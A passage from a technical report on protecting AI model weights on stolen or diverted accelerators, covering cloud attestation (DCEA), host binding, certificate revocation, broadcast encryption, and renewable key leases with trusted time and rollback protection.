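The comparison in step 4 is possible because the processor and the virtual TPM both record how the virtual machine started. TDX has its own measurement registers, several of which correspond to groups of PCRs. For instance, one covers the virtual firmware's settings, which a TPM records in PCRs 1 and 7. Another covers the operating system's kernel and startup options, which a TPM records in PCRs 2 to 5. If the two records differ, the verifier rejects the evidence.

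The main attack DCEA is designed to stop is what Rezabek and colleagues call mix-and-match. The attacker runs the confidential virtual machine on hardware they control and forwards only the TPM requests to a legitimate cloud server. The verifier receives a real Intel report from one machine and a real, cloud-certified TPM report from another. Comparing measurements is not enough to expose this, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. The provider's certificate has to identify the particular TPM, and the hash in step 3 has to link the virtual machine to a key on that TPM's server. The approved host software presumably also has to reject signing requests from virtual machines on other hardware, which is a good reason to measure that software.

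Rezabek and colleagues also prove a theorem about the protocol. Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{TEE}}$ be a mathematical model of an ordinary enclave, and $\mathcal{G}_{\text{CloudTEE}}$ a model of an imaginary enclave that can prove it runs in the cloud. In simplified notation, the theorem is

$$\text{DCEA} + \mathcal{G}_{\text{TEE}} \;\approx\; \mathcal{G}_{\text{CloudTEE}}$$

The symbol $\approx$ means that no outside observer can tell the two sides apart, even when an attacker controls the host's software. In practice, if the verifier accepts the evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM were on the same physical machine. The proof uses universal composability, a framework in which such a result still holds when the protocol becomes part of a larger system. The proof also assumes that the chips are genuine, that nobody has forged a certificate, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware,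 none of which can be checked mathematically.

The prototype ran on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers in the authors' comparison with full support for both versions of the protocol. They timed each operation 500 times. The total delay is

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{TPM quote}} + T_{\text{TDX attestation}} + T_{\text{comparison}}$$

With a virtual TPM, the three parts took about 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2 seconds, or roughly 0.6 seconds in all according to Rezabek and colleagues. A hardware TPM took 0.55 seconds, and TDX attestation on a local test server took 1.1. With both slower figures, the total would be about 1.9 seconds, which hardly matters for a check that runs when a server loads a large model. The prototype covers the processor and the TPM, so a developer would still have to connect the accelerator to this evidence through joint attestation.

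For stolen accelerators, DCEA's weak point is its central assumption that the data-centre operator is a trusted third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is plausible for a large provider whose customers are strangers to one another, but it helps much less when a developer's model runs on the premises of a customer the developer doesn't fully trust. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could certify machines on private premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. They also assume that someone clears sensitive keys from hardware that leaves the protected site, but the main problem with a missing accelerator is that this may not have happened.

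### Endorsements from the owner

Intel has a lighter scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. A server generates an identifier, the Platform Instance Identity, when it first starts. The owner, or a company acting for the owner, signs a statement that the machine with this identifier belongs to a named organisation. A verifier compares the identifier in the statement with the one in the machine's attestation. Unlike DCEA, the scheme doesn't check the host software.

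*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from Intel, specifies the endorsement format. Every endorsement has an expiry date, which Intel's software sets five years ahead by default. The draft recommends shorter periods because it includes no mechanism for withdrawing an individual endorsement. It also recommends a factory reset when a machine changes owners. The reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsements useless.

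Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* considers a server that is stolen and restarted without a factory reset, which a thief has no reason to perform. The server keeps its identifier and can still produce valid "cloud" attestations until the endorsement expires, the provider updates its inventory, or someone triggers revocation. With the default endorsement period, a server stolen in the first month might keep its endorsement for nearly five years. In a workshop paper also titled *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) raise the possibility that a dishonest operator deliberately removes an endorsed machine. They describe both ownership endorsements and DCEA as snapshots that depend on the provider's records.

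A valid endorsement doesn't help someone who keeps a stolen server offline, because nobody is asking for one. It is more useful to a thief who stays online, because a broker that accepts any machine with the right owner's name may still accept the stolen server.

### What binding changes after a theft

Host binding works best when someone takes the accelerator alone. In Tessera, or in a design that seals the model key to the accelerator, the accelerator can unwrap the key by itself. Requiring the host's secret as well stops a stolen accelerator from decrypting the model in another machine. An H100 whose model key existed only in the server's memory already couldn't decrypt the model after being removed. Host binding helps with that card only if a buyer later installs it in an approved type of server and asks the broker for a new key.

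If a thief takes the whole server, the accelerator still has its original processor and TPM, so a split key becomes usable after a restart, just as a sealed one does. Binding the key to the host might still help if the thief leaves a part behind or breaks the motherboard in transit, but a developer can't count on that.

| Method | When it acts | Accelerator moved to another server | Whole server taken |
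|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing to the host's TPM | At each restart | Cannot open the stored key | Opens it as before |
| Splitting the key between chip and host | At each restart | Has one useless share | Has both shares |
| Joint attestation | At key release | Gets no new key, but keeps any key it can open by itself | Still passes if online |
| List of permitted processors | At key release | Gets no new key from a host that is not on the list | Still passes if online, until someone removes it from the list |

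Every method in the table fails if a data centre is seized in place, because the new holder also gets the hosts and can leave each accelerator where it is.

For the same reason, binding adds little against a customer who decides to keep its machines or sells complete servers instead of cards. Binding is meant to stop someone who dismantles equipment, but an eight-GPU server that already holds a working model is worth more intact.

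### Racks, switches and secrets elsewhere

A developer can store part of the key outside the server, so that a thief would have to steal more equipment. That part could be in a device bolted into the rack or in a network switch in another locked room, and the server would fetch it at each start. The switch would have to prove that it holds a secret, because if the server only checked the network address, a thief could give the same address to another switch.

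The servers could also hold the shares for one another. With a method called secret sharing, a developer can divide a key among $n$ servers so that any $t$ of them can reconstruct it and fewer than $t$ learn nothing. Suppose there are 16 servers and $t$ is 12. A thief who takes 11 and restarts them can't recover the key, while the operator can lose 4 and continue. Raising $t$ makes theft harder and reduces the number of failures the operator can survive:

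$$\text{tolerable failures} = n - t$$

Splitting the key into shares held by several devices would be a real obstacle to a thief who can take only some of them. With NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, a developer could reasonably treat the whole rack as the host. But a server needs the other devices' shares only when it restarts, so one that stays powered can keep using the key unless its software keeps checking that the other devices are present. With such checks, disconnecting the server from its neighbours could trigger erasure of the key, but so could a faulty cable.

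Someone who seizes the site gets the rack, the switch and all 16 servers. To stop them from decrypting the model after a restart, at least one share must be held elsewhere by someone who can refuse to send it. An isolated data centre then could not decrypt the model again after restarting, just as it could not if the key were kept only in memory and the broker were elsewhere. The off-site share brings back the outside dependency that sealing avoids, and it does not stop a machine that is already running unless the machine has to renew its permission.

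### Repairs, replacements and moves

Honest operators constantly replace parts, and host binding makes some of these routine repairs require a new key release. When a motherboard fails, its TPM usually has to be replaced too, and the new TPM can't open the sealed copy of the model key. Someone has to approve the new board and arrange for the key to be released again. In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 servers where 2 per cent of motherboards failed each year, this would happen 20 times a year.

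Replacing a processor can cause similar trouble. Intel registers root keys that all the processors in a server share, so replacing one processor probably means registering the whole platform again. Flashbots explains that under Intel's endorsement scheme, maintenance can give a server a new identifier, and the provider must then issue a new endorsement. The provider can issue one only if its inventory already includes the replacement processor. A developer whose policy lists eight particular GPUs has to amend it whenever one of them fails.

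A firmware update changes the PCR values, so a key sealed to the old values can't be unsealed afterwards. The operator has to either reseal the key to the new values before the update or get it from the broker afterwards. Intel's ownership identifier stays the same through security updates, so providers don't have to reissue endorsements for every patch.

Cloud companies also like to move virtual machines between servers, for example to empty one for maintenance, and binding a key to a physical host conflicts with this. In Google's walkthrough, the example virtual machine is set to terminate when its host needs maintenance. It can start again on another host, but it can't use a key sealed to the first one there. A developer could instead approve a pool of hosts, and the operator could then move work within the pool. However, any approved host would also accept an accelerator stolen from another,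 so a thief who took one host and several loose cards might be able to use those cards in it.

A thief might exploit the procedure for replacing hosts. Someone who has just bought stolen cards could report, as an honest technician would, that a motherboard has failed and the same accelerators are now in a new server. The broker can verify the new server but not that the old one is broken. A developer could ask for the failed board, or for confirmation from someone it trusts at the site, and accept a slower repair.

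A site with no outside connection may be unable to get even slow approval for a replacement motherboard. The operator's best option there is to enrol spare motherboards in advance. This keeps the model available after a failure, but anyone who takes over the building also gets working replacements.

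## Revoking a device that has been reported lost

Host binding does little once a thief has the whole server, so a developer that learns of such a loss needs some other response. The usual one is revocation, which means declaring a device's credentials invalid so that parties who check them stop trusting it. A full response has five steps:

1. Identify the missing devices and the model keys they received.
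2. Have the manufacturer mark their certificates as revoked.
3. Refuse them any further keys.
4. Change the model key for the remaining fleet.
5. Encrypt later versions of the model so that the missing devices cannot read them.

These steps only change what other people and machines will accept from the missing device or encrypt for it. None of them sends the device a command, and a command wouldn't reach it if the holder kept it offline.

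### Identifying what is missing

Someone who reports a theft will probably give serial numbers, or perhaps just a rack number, but the key broker's records use other identifiers. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a "universal entity ID" among the items in a GPU's attestation result, and each device's certificates also identify it uniquely. The developer therefore needs a table, preferably made at installation, that matches these identifiers to physical machines. Without one, the developer may have to revoke a whole site to be sure of including eight stolen GPUs.

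The broker's logs should also show which model keys each device received. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, part of the company's reference architecture, tells operators to keep an audit record of key releases. The developer can use that record to work out which versions of the model the new holder might be able to run.

A server's processor has its own identity, separate from the GPUs', with certificates from Intel or AMD. If the developer blocks only the GPUs, a thief could install different ones and request a key again. The developer should therefore block the processor too, for instance by removing it from the list of permitted hosts.

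Identifying a lost device has no effect on it, but can help to find it if it is still online. NVIDIA (2026) reserves the right, in its licence terms for confidential computing, to collect IP addresses along with attestation data, partly for security purposes. An isolated device produces no such data. The response also depends on somebody reporting the loss, which a customer who has quietly sold its servers is unlikely to do.

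### Revocation lists and status checks

A device certificate is a signed statement from the manufacturer that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. The manufacturer can revoke it only by announcing that others should no longer rely on it, because the certificate is an ordinary file and its signature stays mathematically valid.

One way to revoke a lost device's certificate is to add it to a certificate revocation list, a signed file that contains the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates, the time the list was issued and usually when the next one is due. Anyone can download the file and check certificates against it offline. The alternative is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a computer sends a query about a particular certificate and gets a signed reply. Google Cloud (2025) recommends OCSP for its faster responses and lower bandwidth use.

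NVIDIA runs an OCSP service for its device certificates. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, each reply gives the certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and states how long the reply is valid. The documentation's sample reply is valid for 24 hours. Only NVIDIA, as the issuer, can change a certificate's status, so a developer that has lost H100s has to persuade NVIDIA that the loss is real.

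If a device might only be misplaced, the issuer can put its certificate on hold, which is a reversible form of revocation. NVIDIA's attestation results include a warning for certificates on hold. The effect of a revocation depends partly on the verifier's settings. For example, the older Python toolkit in NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs* has an option to accept driver and firmware reference files whose certificates are on hold. The option is off by default and does not apply to the GPU's own certificate.

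Revoking a device gives any verifier that checks revocation status a reason to reject it, including other developers' verifiers. Revocation doesn't change the private key in the chip's fuses, so the chip can still sign attestation reports, and a verifier that skips the status check will treat them as valid.

### Refusing further keys

The developer can stop sending keys to the device without waiting for NVIDIA by adding the device's identifiers to a blocklist in the key broker's policy. This might take minutes. If the broker is on the customer's premises, a customer who has diverted the equipment could prevent the new policy from reaching the broker.

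In NVIDIA's key-release flow, the verifier checks for revoked certificates, and the chip never checks its own status. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the software displays an error when the verifier finds that a GPU's certificate has been revoked. The guide recommends that the user stop using the device and obtain a replacement, but a thief can ignore this advice.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event". This adds no delay to individual requests, but it also means that nothing prompts a new status check while the model is running. A revoked chip that already has a working model therefore receives no order to stop.

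In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the model provider disables a model key. The expected result is that decryption "fails during boot or startup" and the service does not run with stale access. A server that keeps the key only in memory therefore permanently loses access to the model if it crashes or loses power after the key is disabled. Disabling the key does not affect a server that has a sealed copy of it.

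Disabling a model key altogether also stops legitimate servers from restarting. It makes sense as an emergency measure while the developer works out which devices are missing, but after that, blocking only those devices does less damage.

### Changing the model key

The developer can then encrypt the same weights under a new key. If $W$ is the set of weights, $k_1$ the old key and $k_2$ the new one, the two encrypted files are

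$$C_1 = \text{Enc}_{k_1}(W), \qquad C_2 = \text{Enc}_{k_2}(W)$$

A missing device that has $k_1$ can't open $C_2$. If it also has $C_1$, this hardly matters, because both files contain the same model.

Changing the key does help when the thief has the key but not the encrypted weights. A server might hold a sealed copy of $k_1$ but normally fetch the encrypted weights $C_1$ over the network. If the developer replaces $C_1$ with $C_2$ everywhere and deletes the old copies, including backups, the thief may never find a file that the server can open. The change also limits the damage if someone later extracts $k_1$ from the stolen hardware, because $k_1$ will open only old copies of the file.

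With envelope encryption, replacing only the outer key is quick because the encrypted weights file doesn't change, but a device that has already obtained the inner key, which encrypts the weights, can still decrypt that file. The developer therefore has to encrypt the weights again with a new inner key. Sending a terabyte of re-encrypted weights to one site over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take at least 13 minutes, so the work is tedious but feasible. If the developer uses a different inner key for each customer from the beginning, a theft from one customer requires a new file for that customer only.

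The remaining servers also have to switch to the new key. In NVIDIA's acceptance test for key rotation, the expected result is that the new key works and the retired key is unavailable. "Unavailable" here can only mean that the broker no longer releases the retired key, because the test does not erase copies on devices that are out of reach.

In Tessera, the design for edge devices, the developer would send each remaining device a new key blob along with the newly encrypted weights. As a later refinement, Naskar suggests using a separate key for each layer of the network, so that a leaked key exposes only one layer. This wouldn't hinder someone who has the whole device, since the enclave could still derive the key for every layer.

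### Encrypting later versions for everyone else

When the developer releases a better version of the model, every device except the missing ones should be able to open it. An online key broker makes this easy because it can withhold the new key from the missing devices. This is harder when the developer sends one encrypted file to many sites that never contact a broker.

Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption. In *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), Naor, Naor and Lotspiech studied it for devices, such as disc players, that do not update their stored keys. These stateless receivers have only their original keys and whatever arrives with the current message. The sender must encrypt the message so that every permitted device can read it and the revoked devices can't, even if their holders pool all their keys.

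In the simpler of their two methods, called complete subtree, the sender arranges the devices at the bottom of a binary tree. Here is one for eight devices:

```
                  1-8
          1-4             5-8
       1-2   3-4       5-6   7-8
       1 2   3 4       5 6   7 8
```

Each entry in the tree has its own random key, and a device stores the keys on the path from its number to the top. Device 3, for instance, stores the keys for 3, 3-4, 1-4 and 1-8.

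While all the devices are trusted, the developer encrypts the model key $k_1$ once, under the key for 1-8, and every device can open it. Suppose device 3 then goes missing. For the next version of the model the developer picks a new key $k_2$ and has to avoid every tree key that device 3 holds. The largest groups that leave it out are 1-2, 4 and 5-8, which together contain all seven remaining devices. The developer therefore puts three encrypted copies of $k_2$ at the start of the file:

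$$\text{Enc}_{1\text{-}2}(k_2), \quad \text{Enc}_{4}(k_2), \quad \text{Enc}_{5\text{-}8}(k_2)$$

Device 3 can't decrypt any of the encrypted copies. Devices 1 and 2 use the key they share, device 4 uses its own, and the other four use the key for their half of the tree. These seven devices don't need to be notified of the theft or change anything they store.

Naor and colleagues' more efficient method, subset difference, defines each group as all the devices under one entry except those under another. The seven remaining devices then form a single group, "1-8 except 3", which needs only one encrypted copy. However, each device has to store more secret values, from which it computes the keys it needs.

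| Method | 8 devices, 1 revoked: copies of the new key | Secrets per device | 1,024 devices, 8 revoked: copies of the new key | Secrets per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy for each device | 7 | 1 | 1,016 | 1 |
| Complete subtree | 3 | 4 | at most 56 | 11 |
| Subset difference | 1 | 7 | at most 15 | 56 |

The savings matter when space is short. DVD Audio discs reserve 3 megabytes for this data, and Naor and colleagues calculated that subset difference would allow about 250,000 revocations in that space instead of about 10,000. An AI developer has less need to save space. A Tessera blob with the smaller of the two key sizes Naskar allows takes up 256 bytes, so separate blobs for 10,000 devices would total about 2.6 megabytes, which is tiny compared with a large model.

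More important for a stolen accelerator, this kind of revocation works without the device's cooperation. Older schemes replaced some of the devices' stored keys after every revocation, so a machine that was switched off at the time would miss the update and need individual attention. With the tree, the developer revokes device 3 by leaving it out of later messages. The holder can't prevent this by disconnecting the device from the network, because revocation doesn't depend on a message reaching it.

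The same fixed keys let the holder keep opening the old version. Device 3 still has the key for 1-8, which will open the first file in ten years just as it does today. The developer cannot change a file that the holder has already copied.

The holder can also save encrypted files that the device can't open. If the holder of device 3 keeps a copy of the second version and later steals device 5, the key for 5-8 will open that copy. Each new theft may expose every saved version that the newly stolen device was entitled to read. Naor and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a revoked user saves later messages and then registers again under a new identity. They propose treating all unassigned device numbers as revoked, so that a newly issued device can't read messages from before it joined. An AI developer could do the same with accelerators it has not yet installed.

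### What happened with film discs

In 2007, film studios tried revocation with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypted films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. Some of the players were programs on ordinary computers. According to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), analysts had extracted enough keys from these programs to decrypt every disc sold so far.

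That April, AACS LA, the body that licensed the system, announced that it had acted to expire the affected programs' keys. It delivered the expiry information on new film discs. The publisher of WinDVD, one of the affected programs, released an update with new keys on 6 April. HD DVDs issued after 23 April would not play on the old version, according to *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks*.

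*AACS Cracked?* (Schneier, 2006), written when the AACS break was still a rumour, explained the likely effect of revoking a compromised player. Keeping the player offline would not preserve its access to new films, because the revocation would come with the discs. But a player that was never updated might go on playing the discs it could already play. Someone who keeps an accelerator offline is in much the same position, and might go on using the model versions it can already decrypt but not new ones.

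The studios' main difficulty was that many customers had the same program with the same keys. Revoking those keys immediately would have locked out honest customers, so the licensing body had the publishers distribute updates first. Jon Healey of the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted at the time by the digital-rights group EFF, called the process a "blunt instrument". The new versions also had to hide their keys differently, or the analysts could have repeated the attack. The updates took several months to appear, and studios reportedly postponed some releases.

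A developer can revoke a missing accelerator without affecting other chips, because each has its own identity key. But Princeton CITP pointed out that the benefit of revocation depends on how quickly attackers recover, and guessed that they would need about three weeks to extract the new keys. If they were that fast, the licensing body would be almost as well off doing nothing. For accelerators, the equivalent is the time a thief needs to obtain another device with the current model. An attacker who can do that after every release loses very little to revocation.

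### Old answers at disconnected sites

An OCSP status reply remains valid until it expires, even if the issuer revokes the certificate a minute after the reply is signed. According to an internet standard published by the RFC Editor, someone can therefore present an old, unexpired reply as evidence that a revoked certificate is still good. The verifier can include a nonce in its query, and a reply containing that nonce must be new. However, some servers leave the nonce out even when the verifier asks for it, so the standard also recommends short validity periods.

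Many verifiers save replies and use them again, so that they don't need a new one for every check. A saved reply can't contain a nonce that the verifier has only just chosen, so caching gives up that protection. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps each reply until a time limit set by the operator (TTL) or until the reply expires, whichever comes first. If the cache obtains a reply at $t_{\text{fetch}}$ and the reply expires at $T_{\text{next}}$, it can go on supplying that reply for at most

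$$\min(\text{TTL},\; T_{\text{next}} - t_{\text{fetch}})$$

Suppose that NVIDIA issues a 24-hour reply at 06:00, the cache fetches it immediately, and NVIDIA revokes the device at 07:00. With a limit of six hours, the verifier may still treat the device as good until noon. With a limit of 24 hours or more, it may do so until 06:00 the next day. The delay can be longer if the server prepares its replies in advance, as the one Google Cloud describes does, and doesn't prepare a new one promptly after the revocation.

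A site that checks the evidence locally still needs a connection. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local software uses NVIDIA's cloud services to get certificate status and the approved firmware and driver measurements. For sites that can't connect, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises. Staff at a fully disconnected site would have to bring in updates by hand. If the status replies lasted 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's sample, staff would have to do this every day.

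If a delivery is missed, the stored replies expire. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* permits a local cache but requires the system to "fail closed" on expired data, so a server that restarted after the replies expired would not receive its model key. Longer-lasting replies would help the site avoid such failures, but they would also let a revoked device keep passing verification for longer.

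NVIDIA's licence terms partly address this. A customer who caches the data in a product for others must publish how often it caches the data, state that NVIDIA may update it more frequently, and promptly tell users about revocations. These duties help an honest operator's users judge how old the data might be. But someone who has seized the building, with Trust Outpost and the key broker inside it, can keep using the cached "good" replies until they expire, or longer if the verifier relies on a clock that person can set back.

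### Making the device check the list itself

The device could also check its own status instead of only supplying evidence for others to judge. A developer could require the approved software on the device to check a revocation list and erase the model key if the device's identifier is listed. The software would have to repeat the check while the model was running, because a server that checked only at startup could pass once and then stay on.

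The manufacturer's signature would stop a holder who keeps the device offline from forging a revocation list. But the holder controls which files reach the device and can withhold every new list. The list already on the device predates the report of the theft, so it doesn't include the device. If the software accepts that list indefinitely, the model keeps running.

The device could record the version number of the newest revocation list it has received and refuse anything older. This would prevent the holder from replacing a recent list with one from before some earlier revocation. It doesn't help here, because the newest list the device has received still doesn't include the device itself.

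The list therefore needs an expiry date. If $d$ is the device's identifier and $L$ is a correctly signed list that expires at $T_{\text{next}}$, the software should allow the model to run at time $t$ only if

$$d \notin L \;\land\; t < T_{\text{next}}$$

The holder can now use the model only until the last list expires, as long as the device has a trustworthy clock. If the holder can set the clock back, $t$ never reaches $T_{\text{next}}$ and the expiry date has no effect.

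If the isolated device has a reliable clock, it stops when its list expires, whether or not anyone reported it stolen. A device at an honest site also stops if the site loses its connection for long enough. The names on the list matter only for devices that still receive updates. To stop an isolated device, the developer could instead send each device a short-lived permission to continue, without any list, and stop renewing that permission once the device went missing.

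## Making the key lapse unless it is renewed

A device that needs regular permission to keep running stops when its last permission runs out. The developer doesn't have to find the device, send it anything or even know that it is missing. Whoever holds the device can block a revocation command by keeping the device offline, but this also prevents it from receiving renewals.

A key that lapses unless it is renewed is a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues that AI chips need one because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A device gets fresh permission through an exchange called a check-in. An honest customer's device also stops if it misses its check-ins, so it is hard to decide how long each permission should last.

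Encryption alone can't make a permission expire. Some component of the device has to keep count, detect when the permission has run out, and stop the computation or erase the key and the weights. The isolated holder controls the power supply, the disks and the host's software, and may use any of them to stop or restart the count.

### Leasing a model or licensing a chip

A key lease lets a device use a model key for a limited time or amount of work, after which the device must renew the lease or erase the key. An operating licence lets the chip compute for a limited amount of work, whatever model it runs. If a stolen server's key lease expires, the holder can no longer run the developer's model but can still run others, whereas if its operating licence expires, the server can't do any useful work.

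A developer can issue key leases itself, since it already decides which devices get the model key. Operating licences require a chipmaker to build the check into its products and an authority, in most proposals a government regulator, to sign the licences. That authority might keep licensing a diverted server because nobody has told it that the server changed hands.

Most published designs are for operating licences, because they are intended to enforce export controls or restrict the training of dangerous models. An early proposal from the think tank CNAS (2024) would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where applicable, an up-to-date licence.

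O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a system into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence is a signed message that allows a certain amount of work, the meter counts the work, and the throttling action restricts the chip once the allowance is used up. A key lease can use much the same licence and meter, but when the allowance runs out, the device must erase one model and its key while leaving the chip free for other work. Petrie suggests, as a future extension, licences that permit computation only with specific model weights, which would make them similar to key leases.

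A developer who wants the weights on a chip to become unusable when its licence expires has to ask for a complete halt, because a throttled chip can still run the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme from RAND that would let a GPU fall back to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. That would make the chip too slow to train a large model, but someone could still run a stolen one slowly. A hypothetical server that normally produced 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second would still produce 50 per second, or about 4.3 million a day.

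### How a renewal works

The details vary between designs, but a renewal could go as follows:

1. The device generates a random nonce $r$ and keeps it in protected memory.
2. The device or its operator sends $r$ and the device's identifier $d$ to the authority, which may also ask for fresh attestation evidence.
3. The authority decides whether to renew. If it agrees, it signs a permission for an allowance $A$.
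4. The device checks the signature against the authority's public key, and checks that $d$ and $r$ match its own values.
5. The device deletes $r$, so that it can't accept the same permission twice, and adds $A$ to its remaining allowance $a$.
6. The device reduces $a$ as time passes or as it does work.
7. If $a$ reaches zero, the device halts, or erases the key and the weights.

In symbols, the permission is

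$$L = \text{Sign}_{sk}(d,\; r,\; A)$$

where $sk$ is the authority's private signing key. For a key lease, the signed message would also identify the model.

The verifier chooses the nonce during key release to check that the device's evidence is new, but the device chooses it during a renewal to check that the authority's reply is new. A holder who has recorded every earlier permission can't reuse any of them, because each contains an old nonce. If the nonces are 128 bits long, the chance that a new one matches any of several trillion old ones is less than one in $10^{24}$.

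The amount of work that an isolated holder can still get from the model before the key or licence lapses is the residual use. It can't exceed

$$a + \sum_i A_i$$

where $a$ is the allowance left at the moment of isolation, and each $A_i$ is the allowance in an unused permission that the holder has and the device will still accept. With the protocol above there is at most one such permission, which exists only if the authority has already answered the device's latest request. Other designs let an operator save up many permissions, and the sum can then be much larger than $a$.

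### Measuring time on the holder's machine

A developer could enforce a lease in the confidential virtual machine's software, in the chip's firmware or in dedicated circuits. A developer can do only the first without the chipmaker's help. If the lease lasts for a fixed time, the virtual machine's software needs a clock that the holder can't slow down, stop or set back.

*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) lists credential expiry and resource leasing among the uses that depend on trustworthy time. Intel's SGX, an older enclave technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, once offered a trusted-time function, but it has been deprecated since 2020. Later versions of SGX let an enclave read the processor's timestamp counter, a register that goes up at a fixed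 rate. But the operating system can still interrupt the enclave for any length of time, and the counter's value may change during the interruption.

Confidential virtual machines have better protection. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's TDX detects whether the host has shifted the counter while a virtual machine was paused, and raises an error when the machine resumes. AMD's SecureTSC feature keeps each virtual machine's counter rising steadily whatever the host does. Software in either kind of machine can therefore record the counter when a lease arrives and measure how much time has passed since. Time the machine spends frozen should still count against the lease.

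The counter measures elapsed time but doesn't supply the date. After a restart, the software can't tell from the counter whether the server was off for a minute or a year. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, notes that trusted timing services for enclaves don't include a secure way to synchronise with an outside clock. A lease should therefore run for, say, seven days from its arrival rather than until a calendar date, and it should end if the server restarts.

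The server's TPM also has a clock, but someone who owns the TPM can configure it to run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow. With the slowest setting, a seven-day lease would last

$$\frac{7}{1 - 0.325} \approx 10.4 \text{ days}$$

This error has a known limit, so a developer could allow for it by issuing shorter leases. Ordinary clock error is trivial by comparison. In one experiment with Triad, the clocks drifted by about 110 parts per million, or roughly 66 seconds a week.

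In the Triad protocol, enclaves on several machines compare their clocks and occasionally consult a remote time server. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne built an open-source version and attacked it. An attacker who controlled one machine could make its enclave's clock run slow or fast by delaying some of the messages used to calibrate it. A slow clock would extend a lease, and a fast clock also pulled the honest machines' clocks forward. The successor protocol, TriHaRd, resists attackers who control fewer than half of the machines in a cluster. That guarantee doesn't cover a stolen cluster, because whoever holds it controls every machine and the connection to the time server. The developer's software could still end the lease if it can't get a trusted timestamp.

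Counting work avoids most of these difficulties. The software can simply count the tokens it generates, in memory that the host can't read or alter. The holder gains nothing by pausing the machine or tampering with its clock, since the count goes up only when the model produces something. But an unused allowance doesn't go stale, so a holder who keeps the server powered could save it for months until the model was needed for something important. A developer can prevent this by setting both limits. If the lease arrived at $t_0$, the software would generate the next token only if

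$$t - t_0 < T \;\land\; n < N$$

where $T$ is the longest time allowed, $n$ the number of tokens so far and $N$ the most allowed.

### Restoring an old count

If the software saves its count to disk so that the lease can continue after a restart, the holder can reset the count with a rollback attack. The holder copies the disk on the first day, uses up the allowance, shuts the server down and puts the old copy back. The restored file passes every cryptographic check because the machine itself wrote it.

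Confidential computing doesn't ordinarily prevent a machine from returning to an earlier state. *Rollbaccine* (2025) notes that trusted execution environments protect data in memory but leave the disk exposed. *Chimera* (2026) calls the missing property state continuity, meaning that a program resumes after an interruption in the same state as before. In its example, a machine in a voting system can vote twice by returning to an earlier state. With a lease, the machine would use the same allowance twice.

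A counter that only goes up would expose the old file, but Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) report in *CVM-Store* that confidential virtual machines have no such counter in local hardware. An earlier workaround used counters from Intel's SGX, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counters wore out within days. *CVM-Store* instead keeps the counters with a trusted party elsewhere, and *Rollbaccine* copies the disk to other machines. Both approaches are sensible for a cloud service, but an isolated holder can cut the link to the trusted party, or may have taken all the machines that hold the copies.

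The developer could use a permanent counter in the stolen equipment, such as one in a physical TPM. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a version for small devices, where trusted firmware uses a counter and a check at each enclave's creation to block rollback and cloning. Cloning would also matter for leases because two copies of a running virtual machine would each have the full allowance.

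A simpler design keeps both the count and the model key only in the virtual machine's memory. A restart then destroys both and leaves no old count to restore, though the operator has to request the key again. A developer who seals the key instead must also protect the count against rollback. Otherwise, the holder can get a new lease by switching the server off and on.

### Enforcing a lease in the virtual machine

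A developer could add a key lease to the approved software image now, without new chips. The protections that already guard the key and the running program also keep whoever holds the accelerator from removing the lease check.

But the holder still decides when each of the virtual machine's processors runs. If the developer put the check in a separate watchdog program, the holder might freeze the processor running the watchdog while the others went on answering prompts. The check therefore belongs in the loop that produces the output, so that the software can't generate another token without passing it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, similarly recommends tying a firmware check to operations that happen often and are hard to disable.

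When the lease expires, the software should overwrite the model key in its own memory and the decrypted weights on the accelerator. It should also erase any key that could open a sealed copy. Deleting only the model key wouldn't be enough, because a loaded model no longer needs it.

A holder could freeze the whole virtual machine just before it erased anything. The weights would then stay in the accelerator's protected memory, which would help someone planning a physical attack on the chip. But a frozen machine can't answer prompts, and the accelerator accepts work only over the encrypted link from that machine. If the holder resumes the machine, its software reaches the check before producing any output.

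### Licences checked by the chip's firmware

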